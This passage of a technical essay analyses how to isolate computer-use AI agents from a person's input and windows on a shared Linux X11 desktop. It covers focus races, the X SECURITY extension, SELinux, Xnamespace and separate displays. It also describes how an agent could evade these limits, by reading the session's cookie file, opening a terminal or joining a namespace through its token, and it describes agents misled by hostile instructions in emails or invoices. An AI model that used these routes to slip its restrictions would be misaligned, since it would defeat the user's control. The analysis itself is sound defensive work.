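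Bonacci found this much more reliable than asking users to configure each application. It also means that starting an agent to fill in a spreadsheet can expose the contents of an unrelated chat window through the accessibility interface. To keep the agent out of that window, the person would have to restrict its access to the accessibility service as well as to the X display.

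## Working on the same desktop as the agent

An agent that cannot use the accessibility interface usually types into whichever window has the focus, and a person sharing the desktop changes the focus whenever they click on another window. *OpenGCUA* (2026), which presents open software for building computer-use agents, warns that such an agent can't count on having the pointer, the keyboard or the focus to itself while its user is also working.

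### The race for the focus

The model chooses each action from a screenshot, and the desktop can change while it is choosing. Xu (2026) measured the time from screenshot to action in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced, took an average of 6.51 seconds on ten desktop tasks in an Ubuntu virtual machine, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

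Suppose the agent clicks on a spreadsheet cell and takes a screenshot to check the result. The screenshot shows that the cell is selected, so the model correctly decides to type 740. Four seconds after the screenshot, the person clicks on the xterm window and starts typing the password. The agent's tool types 740 two and a half seconds later, and the digits end up in the password.

The risk depends on how often the person changes windows. If they do so once a minute on average, at moments unrelated to the agent's work, a gap of 6.51 seconds will contain at least one change about 10% of the time. If the agent typed 50 amounts, about five of the gaps would contain a change. Some of these changes would be harmless, because the person might switch back in time or the other window might ignore digits.

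Anthropic's batched actions reduce this risk for the agent's text because the click returns focus to the spreadsheet immediately before the agent types. They do not help a person who is halfway through typing the password when the agent clicks.

Agents can also misinterpret what the person has done. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) added nine kinds of disturbance to a standard set of desktop tasks, producing 3,321 test cases. Three of the disturbances resemble the effects of another person at the desktop: stray clicks, minimised programs and overlapping windows. The best of the nine existing models tested, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 24.21% of tasks without disturbances, 22.54% with stray clicks, 20.84% with minimised programs and 19.25% with overlapping windows. These models are old, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a current agent would fail.

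In one case, a stray click opened a menu while the agent was creating a file, and the agent focused on the menu instead. In another, the agent wrongly concluded that its own previous action had closed a window. Sun and colleagues explain that an agent's history contains its own actions and the screenshots, but not what anyone else did in between. They added a second model, the "onlooker", to describe each change on the screen, and trained the main model further. Success rose to 24.37% with stray clicks and 24.51% with minimised programs. Some of this improvement must come from the training, because success on undisturbed tasks also rose, to 27.80%.

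### Checking again before acting

An agent's tool can check the screen again just before it acts. Xu's version takes a new screenshot before each click and compares it with the one the model used. It cancels the click if a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the target has changed markedly, if more than 0.2% of the pixels elsewhere have changed, or if a new window has appeared with a word such as "alert" in its title. The check takes less than a tenth of a second and raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials.

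Xu set the 0.2% limit for a desktop where little moved apart from the clock and a blinking cursor. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, 0.2% is about 4,100 pixels, roughly a 64 by 64 square. A person scrolling through a web page would exceed that immediately and keep stopping the agent. Comparing the area around the target works better on a shared desktop, but it requires a screen position, which a typing action doesn't have. Before typing, the tool should instead query the X server for the window that has the focus and stop if it isn't the spreadsheet.

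*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence on checks of this kind, from web browsers. It tested ten open-source agents on 14 cases in which a web page changed between the agent's observation and its action. Every agent failed with at least one kind of change. The three that selected buttons and links by their identity in the page instead of by screen position resisted layout changes. If the intended button had disappeared, their action usually failed instead of hitting something else.

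Jiang and colleagues then tried two remedies on one of the agents that had failed every case. Telling it to be cautious about page updates made no measurable difference. Checking for changes immediately before each action prevented all the failures over ten runs of each case, with a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the check and the action. If a focus check on the desktop left the same gap, the person who changes windows once a minute would interfere with about 0.2% of the agent's typing actions instead of 10%.

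Such a check can catch only the changes it monitors. *Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents across several devices, reports a very small browser test with two attempts per condition. The system rejected actions based on an outdated version of the page if it had recorded a newer one, but it missed changes it had not recorded. The browser check in *Atomicity for Agents* would also miss a change of focus between desktop windows, because it monitors only the web page.

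A time limit is not enough either. Cua's driver can use an optional program to find buttons and text in a screenshot, and it rejects a click based on such a screenshot if the screenshot is more than 60 seconds old. That limit is about nine times Xu's average gap, so the person's click on xterm would fall well within it.

No check before typing can rule out a collision. The person may click on another window after the tool types the 7 but before it types the 4. Checking before every keystroke would help, but the server might still process the person's click between the check and the keystroke.

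### A painted cursor for the agent

The tool can avoid much of the race by not moving the person's pointer or changing their focus. Cua's driver draws a separate cursor for each agent. The person's pointer stays where it is while the agent's cursor moves to a button or drags text. Bonacci explains that with a shared pointer, the person couldn't use the desktop while the agent worked.

The painted cursor only shows where the agent is acting. The driver delivers the action separately, trying the accessibility interface first. According to Cua, it then tries input addressed to a particular window and, for web pages, the browser's own control channel. None of these methods requires bringing the window to the front. *OpenGCUA* recommends a similar order.

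Some applications accept text only when they have the real focus. For these, the driver brings the window to the front, delivers the input and then restores the previous application. Anything the user types during this interruption, however short, can go into the agent's window. An agent built on *OpenGCUA* coordinates with the user before taking the foreground, which is sensible if the user may be typing a password.

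Several agents can use the driver at once, each with its own cursor, but Cua says they all "share one screen, keyboard, and focus". The driver handles their direct input one action at a time, which keeps the agents from interrupting one another. The person's keystrokes don't pass through the driver, so this queue can't protect them. Cua does test for interference, and a background action passes only if the focus, the window order, the real pointer and the frontmost application all stay the same.

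A separate cursor does not give the person any privacy, because the driver still has all the access of an ordinary X client. It can capture the spreadsheet window alone, which keeps the terminal out of the agent's routine screenshots, but it can also capture the whole screen. *OpenGCUA* likewise lets the agent choose which window to inspect, partly because a full-desktop screenshot may show the user's activity instead of the agent's task. Capturing a single window makes accidental disclosure less likely but does not prevent deliberate disclosure.

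### Several pointers and keyboards in X

The X server can also separate the person's input from the agent's. Version 2 of the X input extension, whose raw events bypass a keyboard grab, supports more than one pair of pointer and keyboard on a display. Each pair has its own real cursor and input focus, and physical devices can be attached to any pair.

If the agent had its own pointer and keyboard pair, the person's click on xterm would move only the person's focus. The agent could type 740 into the spreadsheet while the person typed the password, without either interfering with the other. This addresses the cause of the race, whereas a painted cursor avoids the race only when the application cooperates.

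The main difficulty is that most X programs, including many window managers, are written for a single pointer and a single focus. They may misbehave when two pointer-keyboard pairs act on the same window, or move the wrong focus when someone clicks. The agent's tool also has to send its input through the second pair, or its keystrokes will still go to whichever window the person has focused.

The arrangement prevents collisions but does not restrict access. Both pairs belong to the same display, so a client that types through one can still monitor the other. A second focus keeps a person from accidentally typing a password into the agent's window, but it does not otherwise protect the password from the agent.

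### Where a keystroke came from

If the person and the agent must share a terminal, it would help to know which of them typed a command. Ordinary KeyPress events lack this information. The newer events of the X input extension include a device number, and the server gives XTEST input its own virtual device, so a program written for these events can separate XTEST keystrokes from those of the physical keyboard. However, xterm relies on the ordinary events. The device number also does not show whether a person or a program is operating the device.

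In *Overhaul*, Onarlioglu, Robertson and Kirda (2016) modified Linux and the X server so that a program could use the microphone, camera, clipboard or screen contents only if a person had just interacted with it through a physical device. XTEST input isn't marked the way SendEvent input is, so they had to make the server label every event with the driver or extension that produced it.

When someone clicks on the camera button in a video program, the modified server checks that the click came from hardware. It then reports the program's identity and the time to the kernel. When the program tries to open the camera, the kernel allows access if the click was recent enough. A limit of less than one second sometimes blocked legitimate programs, but a two-second limit did not. The system also displays an alert that other programs cannot cover, which includes a picture the user chose to show that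 the alert is genuine.

This would stop a misled agent from switching on the camera with a simulated click. It would also stop most agents from working, because an agent needs screenshots long after the person last clicked on its window. Onarlioglu and colleagues say their system does not support programs that regularly capture the screen without user interaction. People who control the computer by dictation could have similar trouble.

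Recent input is also weak evidence of what the user wanted. Someone may click in a program for one purpose just before it opens the microphone for another. Onarlioglu and colleagues accept this weakness because their approach works with existing programs. They say the design in *User-Driven Access Control*, by Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, links a user's action more strongly to the permission it grants, but that design requires developers to build special controls into their applications. *Overhaul* and its alerts would not keep the agent from reading keystrokes, which the prototype does not protect.

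More recently, *OAMAC* (Mohammed and Orak, 2026) proposes that Linux should control access according to how a program was started, which avoids having to determine who pressed a key. The prototype labels a program as physical if someone started it from the local desktop or console, remote if it came from a network login, and service if it runs in the background. Programs inherit the label of the program that launched them. In tests, the prototype blocked remote users from sensitive kernel settings even when they had full administrator rights, while local users could work normally.

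Mohammed and Orak considered using the input device as evidence and decided against it. They argue that the Linux kernel does not reliably tell its security checks whether input came from a physical or a virtual keyboard, and that guessing from the hardware would be fragile. They give this as the reason for a design choice and offer no experiment to support it. Their argument is compatible with *Overhaul*, which had to modify both the X server and the kernel to obtain this information.

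The labels would not separate the person from the agent in the invoice example. The person started the agent from the local desktop, so both count as physical. Even an agent with a different label could type a command into the person's xterm, and the resulting program would inherit xterm's label. The paper acknowledges a similar case, in which programs operated through remote desktop software appear local to the kernel.

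### An agent with its own keyboard

An agent with its own hardware breaks the assumption that hardware input comes from a person. *HIDAgent* (Bigham, 2026) describes a kit that operates a computer from outside. A converter captures the computer's video output, and a second computer runs the agent. A small microcontroller sends the agent's actions over USB and appears to the target computer as an ordinary keyboard and mouse. The parts cost less than $30, and the target computer needs no additional software.

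Bigham built five prototypes and informally tested two agents on Android, iOS, Mac and Windows. Both could suggest and complete some steps of simple tasks, such as opening a new note, but they often missed their targets on large desktop screens. Bigham also intends the kit for Linux but reports no test there.

On a Linux desktop, this input would reach X through the same path as the person's typing. It would not have the SendEvent mark or come from the XTEST device, and *Overhaul* would accept it as a person's input. The server could still give the additional keyboard its own device number, so a user who knew about the device could recognise it. Some systems, including Macs, ask for permission before they accept a new keyboard, but that permission covers the device, not each keystroke.

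This arrangement gives the user more privacy than an ordinary agent tool because the agent is not an X client and can't monitor the keyboard through the server. It sees only the screen, where a hidden password does not appear. However, it could get around this limit by typing a command that starts an X client on the desktop. The focus race also remains, since a second keyboard normally types into the same focused window as the first.

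### Telling people from machines by their timing

Keystroke rhythm might identify the typist when the device cannot. *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk* (Lotto, Marchiori and Conti, 2026) studies this as a defence against USB devices that pose as keyboards. Its detectors use only how long each key stays down and how much time passes before the next press. They do not need a sample of a particular user's typing, and the classifier's input does not include which keys the user pressed.

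The human data came from a public collection of 18,816 typing sessions. To create machine versions, the researchers kept the text of each session and replaced its timing, using 12 methods that ranged from simple random delays to neural networks trained on human typing. Because the human and machine versions had the same text, a detector could not succeed by recognising differences in the text.

The study measures success by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random machine session as more machine-like than a random human one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. A detector trained on a mixture of four methods scored above 0.9 against nine of the 12 methods and 0.887 against another. It scored only about 0.71 against the remaining two, which were fairly simple. One copied pairs of timings from human data, and the other chose each timing based on the previous one.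 The neural networks were easier to detect than either.

The detector's performance improved quickly up to about 70 keystrokes and levelled off between 70 and 100. That is too slow for many uses on a shared desktop, because typing the amount 740 takes three keystrokes and a harmful command may take fewer than 70. A detector could therefore report that a long passage was probably automated, but it could not reliably stop a short command before it ran.

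Lotto and colleagues do not give a false-positive rate for everyday use, and a ROC-AUC score cannot replace one. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of 70-keystroke passages, someone who typed 14,000 keystrokes in a day would trigger about two false alarms. The study also did not send the machine timings through real USB devices, where the hardware and operating system would alter them. Nor did it test passages that mixed human and automated typing, which would be common when an agent and a person took turns typing into the same focused window.

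Keystroke timing could still support a warning, a request for confirmation or a later review of a terminal session. For an agent that behaves as intended, a log kept by its own input tool would be more accurate, because it could record every keystroke with the time and the target window. The log would miss anything typed by another program that the agent had started, which timing might help detect. But a timing detector has to observe the keyboard, so the person must trust another program with the password.

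Detection errors would most harm people who type in unusual ways. The study's data does not cover every accessibility tool or input method. Someone with a tremor may produce timings that are rare in the training data, and dictation software or a text expander may enter a whole sentence at machine speed. The detector would correctly identify that sentence as software input but wrongly treat it as unwanted. A request for confirmation would slow these users down, but a terminal that discarded the suspicious input could prevent them from working.

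## Restricting the agent's connection on a shared display

Secure Keyboard, the SendEvents setting and a focus check before typing all leave the agent's tool with the same access as an ordinary client. The SECURITY extension, added to X in 1996, removes some of that access. If a person starts the tool as an untrusted client, the X server refuses many of its requests about other programs or responds as if there were nothing to find.

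### A second cookie

The server sets a client's trust level according to the cookie it connects with. *Security Extension Specification* (Wiggins, 1996) describes how a trusted client asks the server to generate a new authorization and receives an identifying number and a new cookie. Any program that later connects with this cookie gets the trust level the first client requested, or is untrusted if that client didn't specify one. The server does not examine the program itself, so the same spreadsheet is trusted if it connects with the session's ordinary cookie and untrusted if it connects with the new one.

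Each authorization has a timeout, 60 seconds by default, which runs only while no client is using the authorization. If an agent tool starts a new xdotool process for every action, each connection lasts only a moment, so the authorization could expire between actions. For example, if the agent waits two minutes for the person to approve a payment, the authorization expires and the next click fails. With a timeout of zero, the authorization never expires.

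A trusted client can also revoke an authorization. The server then disconnects every client that used it and refuses new connections that use it, so the person can stop the agent's tool without searching for its processes. The spreadsheet should have its own untrusted cookie. Otherwise, revoking the agent's cookie will also close the spreadsheet and lose any unsaved amounts.

### The keyboard rule

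For the keyboard, Wiggins specified a test based on an imaginary key press. The server works out who would receive a key event at that moment, given the input focus, the pointer position, any keyboard grab and the events that clients have asked for. If the event would reach no untrusted client, the server does the following:

- It reports every key as up when an untrusted client asks for the state of the keyboard, and also in the key-state reports that it sends unasked.
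- It refuses an untrusted client's keyboard grab, with the reply that another client already holds the keyboard.
- It ignores an untrusted client's request to move the focus.
- It does not activate an untrusted client's passive grabs.

While the person types a password in a trusted xterm window, a key press would reach only xterm, so all four restrictions apply to the agent's tool. The zeros close the key-state gap in Secure Keyboard. Untrusted clients also cannot change the keyboard's layout or settings, regardless of which client would receive the next key press.

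If the person clicks on an untrusted spreadsheet and types there, the key press reaches an untrusted client, and the restrictions lapse for every untrusted client, including those unrelated to the spreadsheet. A person who relies on the extension should therefore type passwords only in trusted windows.

### Windows, images and the clipboard

When an untrusted client names a trusted client's window in a request, the server generally replies that no such window exists. The client therefore cannot ask for the window's key events, draw in it or close it. Wiggins made exceptions for requests that list windows and report their size and position. An untrusted agent could find out that a window is in the lower left of the screen, and notice when it moves, without seeing its contents.

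Wiggins wanted to make it impossible for an untrusted client to get the image of a trusted window without a trusted client's help. The server therefore has to block indirect routes as well as refuse direct requests. When a client copied the image of its own window, some servers included the pixels of any window on top of it, so the specification requires the server to fill those areas with a pattern instead. A client could also open a window with no background, which would show whatever had been on the screen before, so the server has to supply a background.

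In X, copied text stays in the program it was copied from, not in a central store, and that program sends it to other programs on request. Under the specification, if an untrusted client requests text that a trusted program holds, the server itself replies that there is none.

Wiggins's specification lists possible restrictions on properties, which are named pieces of data attached to windows, such as a window's title. Each server can choose which restrictions to apply. Wiggins did not set a fixed rule because programs use properties to communicate in too many ways, and some properties hold more sensitive data than others.

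Wiggins required the server to divide X's other extensions into secure and insecure ones but let its developers decide which were secure. When an untrusted client asks which extensions are available, the server omits the insecure ones. If the client guesses the number that identifies an insecure extension, its requests to that extension fail.

### What the current code does

The server's code is stricter than the specification in some places and looser in others. Debian's trixie release packages X.Org's source file for the extension, *security.c*, with Xwayland, the X server that runs X programs under Wayland. The file allows untrusted clients to use only two other extensions: BIG-REQUESTS, which lets a client send long requests, and XC-MISC, which helps it find unused identification numbers. Because XTEST and the X input extension are blocked, an untrusted agent cannot simulate keystrokes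 through XTEST or receive the raw events that bypass a keyboard grab.

The list has not always worked this way. openSUSE's *security Revert behavior of extension access for co.patch* reverses a change that had blocked only three named extensions, not including XTEST, and allowed all the others. The restored code kept a comment from the version it replaced, which wrongly described the permitted extensions as ones that untrusted clients should not have. González later corrected the comment in *xserver*. Someone who depends on the restriction should test it on the server they run.

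An untrusted client can still use SendEvent, but it can send only three kinds of event to a trusted window, and none of them represents a key or a mouse button. This protects every trusted program, even one that doesn't check for the mark on sent events. An xterm window running inside a Gtk application has to accept sent keystrokes, but it would still be safe from those sent by an untrusted agent.

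The code does not contain the test of the imaginary key press. It never lets an untrusted client read the state of the keyboard or set the focus, even when the person is typing in an untrusted window, which is stricter than the 1996 rule. But it permits keyboard grabs without checking which client would otherwise receive the keystrokes, so it appears to let an untrusted client take the keyboard while the person is typing a password in xterm. Even under the original rule, a client could have grabbed the keyboard while the person was typing in an untrusted window and then kept it.

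Secure Keyboard covers this gap because only one client can hold the keyboard at a time. The SECURITY extension blocks the key-state queries and raw events that make Secure Keyboard weak by itself. Together, the two protect a password much better than either does alone.

The code also lets an untrusted client grab the whole server. A request to revoke the agent's authorization would have to wait until the grab ended, so the person needs another way to stop the agent's process.

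The clipboard is less protected than the specification suggests, because the file registers no check on requests for copied text. The program that holds the text delivers it by writing a property on the requesting program's window. A trusted password manager can write to an untrusted window, so an untrusted client that requests a copied password may get it. The file does prevent untrusted clients from changing properties on trusted windows, so the person cannot paste an invoice total from an untrusted spreadsheet into a trusted email program.

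Users' reports fit this reading. On the FreeBSD Forums, a user who tried the extension reported that an untrusted program could not take screenshots, follow other windows' events or type into them, but could still read the copy buffer. A tester at Mozilla who made one of Firefox's processes untrusted could not copy and paste from it. Someone running an agent would want nearly the reverse, and copying a password is riskier than typing it.

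Untrusted clients can also read properties on trusted windows, including titles. A terminal window's title often shows the name of the remote machine, and a browser's shows the name of the page, so an agent could learn something about the person's work even without a screenshot.

### The invoice agent as an untrusted client

If the person gives the agent's tool an untrusted cookie and changes nothing else, the agent can no longer disturb the password prompt by typing there. But it can't enter the invoices either, because the spreadsheet is trusted and the tool cannot see or operate it. To let the agent enter them, the person has to restart the spreadsheet as an untrusted client too.

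Even then, the usual tools do not work. Programs such as scrot capture the entire screen by copying the root window's image, which the server blocks, so the tool has to capture the spreadsheet's window alone. xdotool's default method relies on XTEST, which the server also blocks, so the tool has to send the digits 740 with SendEvent. The server allows this between untrusted clients, but the spreadsheet may still discard the digits.

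If the spreadsheet accepts keystrokes sent with SendEvent, the arrangement solves three problems. The agent's tool cannot move the focus, so it does not divert the rest of a half-typed password into a cell. The agent's keystrokes still go to the spreadsheet when the person clicks another window or xterm grabs the keyboard. The terminal cannot appear in the agent's screenshots.

The SECURITY extension has no effect on the accessibility interface, which bypasses the X server. An agent with access to that interface could still fill in a trusted spreadsheet or read a trusted terminal.

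The cookie file is another weak point. An agent with a command-line tool that runs under the person's own account can normally read the session's ordinary cookie and start another program as a trusted client. The untrusted cookie restricts the agent only as long as the agent does not look for the ordinary one. To enforce the restriction, the person has to run the agent under a separate account or in a sandbox that hides the file.

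Peter Hofmann, who tried the extension and whose findings OSNews quotes, wrote that X11 keylogging is only one of many concerns when a program is not sandboxed and has full access to a person's files and network. A reader commenting on the report argued that isolating the windows of programs under the same account achieves little, because the programs already share a security domain in which one can alter the files and settings that another depends on. Another reader replied that the graphical interface exposes things that files often do not, such as a password on its way to a remote machine or a bank balance on the screen.

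The first argument holds for an agent with a shell in the person's account, which has easier ways to do harm than through X. The second holds for an agent that can only take screenshots, click and type. Such an agent cannot rewrite the person's settings unless it can reach a window that allows it, so restricting which windows it can reach helps a good deal.

### Two agents on one display

The extension divides clients into only two groups, trusted and untrusted. Wiggins stated in the earlier analysis that trusted clients would be protected from untrusted ones, but that untrusted clients would not be protected from each other. The design was meant to allow more groups later.

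One agent might enter invoices in a spreadsheet while a second answers customers' emails in an untrusted browser. If an email contained instructions that misled the second agent, its tool could copy the image of the spreadsheet and send false amounts to it, because the tool and the spreadsheet are both untrusted. Giving each agent its own cookie lets a person revoke the cookies separately, but does not put the agents in separate groups.

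The FreeBSD user ran into what may be a harmless case of this. The user created two accounts, each with its own cookie, and started Firefox in both. The second launch opened a new window in the first account's Firefox, even though the user had locked down the permissions on both home directories and could see no obvious link between the accounts. Firefox has traditionally looked for a running copy of itself through properties on X windows. That would explain the result, since two untrusted clients can exchange messages through these properties whatever accounts they run under.

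Hofmann gave the same limit as a reason the extension could not fix X's insecurity. If the browser is untrusted, any untrusted sandboxed program can spy on it. Hofmann concluded, "You want a proper per-client isolation instead."

### SSH and the cost of being untrusted

The extension's main use has been in SSH, a program for logging in to other machines. SSH can forward X connections, so a program on a remote machine can open its windows on the user's own display. A compromised remote machine could use such a connection to monitor everything else on the display. OpenSSH, the most common version, therefore lets the user connect remote programs as untrusted clients with the -X option or as trusted clients with -Y.

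In the 2013 discussion that Daniel Richard G. started, Coopersmith said he knew of no other application that used the extension, and that many SSH users turned the protection off as "too painful". According to *X server SECURITY extension should be enabled* (2017), a bug report from a Debian user, Debian had modified its SSH so that -X turned the protection off, just as -Y did. Debian's X server also lacked the extension by default, because the packager had to select it when building the server. If someone connected from a machine with an unmodified SSH client, requests for untrusted forwarding failed.

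The extension is in the X.Org source code, but an installed server may have been built without it, as Debian's example shows. Anyone planning to restrict an agent this way should therefore check first, even though OSNews describes the extension as part of every X.Org installation.

Uecker (2017) wanted to run remote programs as untrusted clients, but reports in *X SECURITY* that they were so slow that always trusting them was the only practical choice. Uecker asked X.Org's developers to make more extensions available to untrusted clients, particularly RENDER, which programs use to draw smooth text and transparent shapes.

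In *X SECURITY*, Jackson (2017) saw no fundamental obstacle and thought that covering all extensions should be fairly straightforward. But Jackson called an untrusted remote client "a weird thing to want", and asked how people who can't trust a program to behave peacefully towards other clients can trust it to do what they expect when they type into it.

The objection is a good one for a terminal on a compromised machine, where the person may type passwords into the untrusted window itself. It is weaker for a computer-use agent, because the person can have the agent copy invoice amounts without giving it any secrets, and can check the totals afterwards. It is normal to trust an agent with a spreadsheet while keeping it away from a password prompt.

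In *X SECURITY*, Packard (2017) thought that RENDER and PRESENT, which puts finished images on the screen, posed no more serious risks than the core protocol. Packard suggested separating extensions that improve on something the core protocol already does from those that add new abilities. Under that division, RENDER would be open to an untrusted agent, while XTEST would presumably need a closer look. The following March, Uecker (2018), in *X SECURITY*, offered to write the patch and also asked for isolation between untrusted clients. The trixie code still lists only the original two extensions.

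In Hofmann's trial, untrusted programs without other extensions could not adjust their size to the screen, had broken keyboard layouts and lost 3D acceleration. Many did not work at all, though Firefox ran without trouble. The Mozilla tester, however, found that one Firefox process lost access to accelerated graphics and slowed down severely. Hofmann confirmed that the extension prevented keylogging and rated it "somewhat useful" in its current state. Improving it would take work on both the server and the programs, including a new clipboard protocol.

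Some of these losses, such as plain text and missing animation, matter little in a spreadsheet that only software uses. A broken keyboard layout is more serious, because the agent's tool has to convert each character into the right key number. A spreadsheet that crashes when the server refuses a request is unusable. The person would have to test each application.

### Privileges in place of two groups

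In the slides for *Securing X*, Packard proposed keeping the extension's two levels but reversing the usual practice, so that most clients would be untrusted. Only clients that needed an operation from a short privileged list would be trusted. The list includes selecting events on other clients' windows, copying their images, grabbing keys on the root window, managing windows and using the testing extensions. Accessibility software such as a dictation program could still use XTEST, but a calculator could not.

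An agent's tool would still be hard to restrict because it needs to type. The person would be tempted to give it the same trust as the dictation program, and it could then type anywhere. The proposal would improve privacy by reducing the number of programs that can read the keyboard, but a fully trusted agent would still be one of them.

Packard also listed several ways for the server to recognise a privileged client: by its authorization data, by the user or group it runs under, or by a label that the operating system attaches to its process. An agent with a shell can copy an authorization cookie from a file, but it cannot normally change its own user account or process label. Copying a cookie would therefore not give the agent privileges on a server that identified privileged clients by user account or process label.

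X.Org has had a framework for such policies since release 7.2, according to its wiki page *Security*. *X Access Control Extension Specification* (Walsh, 2009) describes this framework, XACE, as a set of hooks, which are points in the server's code where the server calls a security module. When a client requests the image of a window, for example, the server passes the module the client, the window and the kind of access requested. The module can let the request continue or return an error. Each module contains its own policy, so developers can write different policies without changing the rest of the server. The SECURITY extension now runs as one of these modules.

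The hooks cover sending and receiving events, accessing input devices, and reading or writing window properties, among other things. They also allow several clipboards with the same name, so a module could give the agent's programs one clipboard and the person's programs another. This would be better than the SECURITY extension's behaviour, since the agent could copy between its own windows without seeing a password the person copied elsewhere.

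Walsh acknowledged gaps. For some extensions, a module could only allow everything or nothing. The code that delivers events needed revision before a module could properly control delivery to each client, and the direct path between programs and the graphics hardware still needed securing. The wiki page says XACE inherited the SECURITY extension's coverage problems. Jackson was more confident eight years later and credited work on SELinux with putting hooks "in all the right places".

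SELinux is a Linux security system that labels every process and uses a central policy to control what each label may do. *Securing The X Window System With SELinux* extends this approach to X by defining classes of objects and permissions for each class. A policy could give the agent's tool the label "agent", allow it to send events to windows with the same label, and deny it access to the keyboard. A second agent could have a different label, which is not possible with the SECURITY extension's two groups. Programs normally inherit the label of the agent that starts them, so starting a new client from the command line would not remove the restriction.

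The policy is difficult to write because ordinary desktop programs constantly read one another's properties, exchange clipboard data and respond to the window manager, and a policy that doesn't allow one of these interactions breaks something. An administrator might accept that work for a machine that handles classified documents, but few people would do it to have an agent fill in a spreadsheet.

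### Namespaces in XLibre

A newer extension, Xnamespace, tries to separate clients without a detailed policy. It puts them into groups called namespaces, and a client in one namespace cannot see or affect the clients in another. The name and the idea come from the Linux feature behind containers, in which a program can run almost as if it were alone on the machine. The extension's developer announced it on X.Org's mailing list in March 2025, in *RFC* (Weigelt, 2025).

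Weigelt wanted to avoid the crashes that the SECURITY extension causes in programs that do not handle refusals. Xnamespace therefore tries to return a normal-looking result instead of an error, so that the client does not detect the restriction. In one example from an update ten days later, the server internally added the namespace's name to each clipboard's name, so that programs in different namespaces used different clipboards. In the other, each namespace had its own invisible root window for properties, where programs could leave messages for one another without reaching other namespaces.

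This suits the person with two agents better than dividing clients into trusted and untrusted. The invoice agent and its spreadsheet could share one namespace, and the email agent and its browser another. The person's own programs could run in the root namespace, which is unrestricted and can see all the others.

According to Weigelt's documentation, *Xnamespace extension v1.0*, the server reads the list of namespaces from a file when it starts and cannot add more while it is running. Setting up a namespace for another agent therefore means restarting the graphical session. The server assigns each client to a namespace by its authentication token, so an agent that can read the root namespace's token can join that namespace, just as an untrusted agent can use the ordinary cookie. The documentation says that clients cannot send messages or use resources across a boundary, but it does not mention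 XTEST or queries about the state of the keyboard. Those act on the shared input devices instead of on another client's windows, so the stated rules don't settle whether an agent in one namespace could type into another or monitor a password being typed there.

At the time of the March announcement, Weigelt called the Xnamespace extension a very early version that was not yet usable in practice. It did not become part of X.Org's server. Weigelt started a separate version of the server, XLibre, and Linuxiac's *XLibre Xserver v25.0 (Beta) Marks Official Debut* listed Xnamespace among the improvements in the first release. XLibre now lists it as a current feature.

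Linuxiac reports that Weigelt explained the split by saying that X.Org's maintainers had blocked substantial contributions and that Weigelt's work had then disappeared from the site where X.Org is developed. This is one side of a general dispute about contributions, and it includes no technical objection to namespaces. The X.Org developers' earlier remarks suggest a shortage of time and interest more than opposition. In 2013, Hutterer pointed to XACE before closing the request for a safer keyboard grab. Daniel Richard G. then asked whether it would make sense to build a small extension on XACE for password programs, but nobody replied in the report.

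## Giving the agent a display of its own

The SECURITY extension, SELinux and Xnamespace are all meant to isolate mutually untrusted programs that share one X server. Another option is to start a second X server and connect the agent only to that. Anthropic's and OpenAI's current developer instructions both use this approach.

### What a second X server separates

Each X server has its own windows, input focus and record of which keys are down. A client's requests, including SendEvent and XTEST requests, apply only to the server that receives them. A SetInputFocus request therefore cannot name a window on another display, and a keyboard grab takes only one server's keyboard. If the agent's input tool connects only to the agent's display, it cannot address the person's xterm window through X, and it can type 740 by whichever method the spreadsheet accepts.

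The person's typing stays private for a similar reason. The kernel sends input from the physical keyboard to the person's X server, not the agent's, so the agent can't learn what the person types from key-state queries or raw events on its own display. Screenshots of that display show only the agent's desktop.

Secure Keyboard also becomes more useful. On a shared display, the agent's XTEST keystrokes end up in the password, so the person has to stop the agent before using it. With two displays, Secure Keyboard grabs only the input on the person's display, and the agent can keep working. Other programs on the person's display can still read the keyboard.

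An agent on its own display can't use what the person already has open. Most programs can't move to another display while running, so the person has to open the spreadsheet again on the agent's display, copy the invoices there and collect the result. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* describes the opposite arrangement, available on Macs and Windows PCs, in which Claude works in the person's own applications. This takes almost no preparation, but there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications".

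### A virtual display under the person's account

The usual program for a second display is Xvfb, an X server that draws to memory instead of a screen. According to Ubuntu's manual page, it needs no display hardware or physical input devices. Its developers intended it mainly for testing X servers, but people soon found other uses, such as running graphical programs in the background.

A virtual display uses little memory. OpenAI reports good results with a desktop of 1440 by 900 pixels, and an image of that size takes up about 5 megabytes at four bytes per pixel. The programs on the display need far more memory. Xvfb starts with an empty screen, so Anthropic adds a window manager, a panel for launching programs, and applications such as Firefox and LibreOffice.

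If the agent runs under the person's own account, however, it can still connect to the person's display if it has a command-line tool. A program chooses which display to use when it opens a connection, and OpenBSD's manual says the user's copy of the cookie is usually in a file called .Xauthority in the home directory. The agent can therefore get around a separate display as easily as it gets around an untrusted cookie. Taking away the command-line tool may not help, because an agent that can click and type may be able to open a terminal on its own display and enter commands there.

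An agent on a virtual display might also read or operate the person's applications through the accessibility interface, without connecting to their display. Programs on the two displays may share one accessibility service if they belong to the same login session.

This arrangement is still a good defence against mistakes, because an agent that only types and clicks on its own desktop cannot put an invoice amount into the password or move the person's focus. It offers little protection if the agent is following a hostile instruction in an invoice.

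### A nested display in a window

A nested X server shows the agent's whole desktop inside a window on the person's display. One such program is Xephyr, which OpenBSD's manual page describes as "a real X server" that uses the window as its screen. An older program, Xnest, passes drawing requests on to the person's server and is limited to what that server can do.

A nested display lets the person watch the agent without a remote viewer and step in by clicking on the window. It separates the agent no better than Xvfb does, and the cookie file is just as exposed if the agent's display and the person's run under one account.

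However, when the nested window has the person's focus, everything the person types goes into the agent's display, including a password meant for the terminal. Turning on Secure Keyboard in the person's xterm prevents this by grabbing the keyboard, which keeps the person's keystrokes away from the nested window. Unlike Xvfb, the nested server also has to be a client of the person's display. The agent's programs don't get to use that connection, but a flaw in the nested server could give them access to it.

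### A separate account or a container

Running the agent under its own user account keeps it from reading the person's cookie, provided the home directory's file permissions are set correctly. The agent also needs a separate display. A Qubes OS developer warned in 2011 on the blog The Invisible Things that two programs on one X server have no isolation from each other, even if they run under different accounts.

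A separate account requires little beyond some administration, such as setting up a folder where the person and the agent can exchange invoices. But the agent can still see anything visible to every account, and it shares the machine's network connection.

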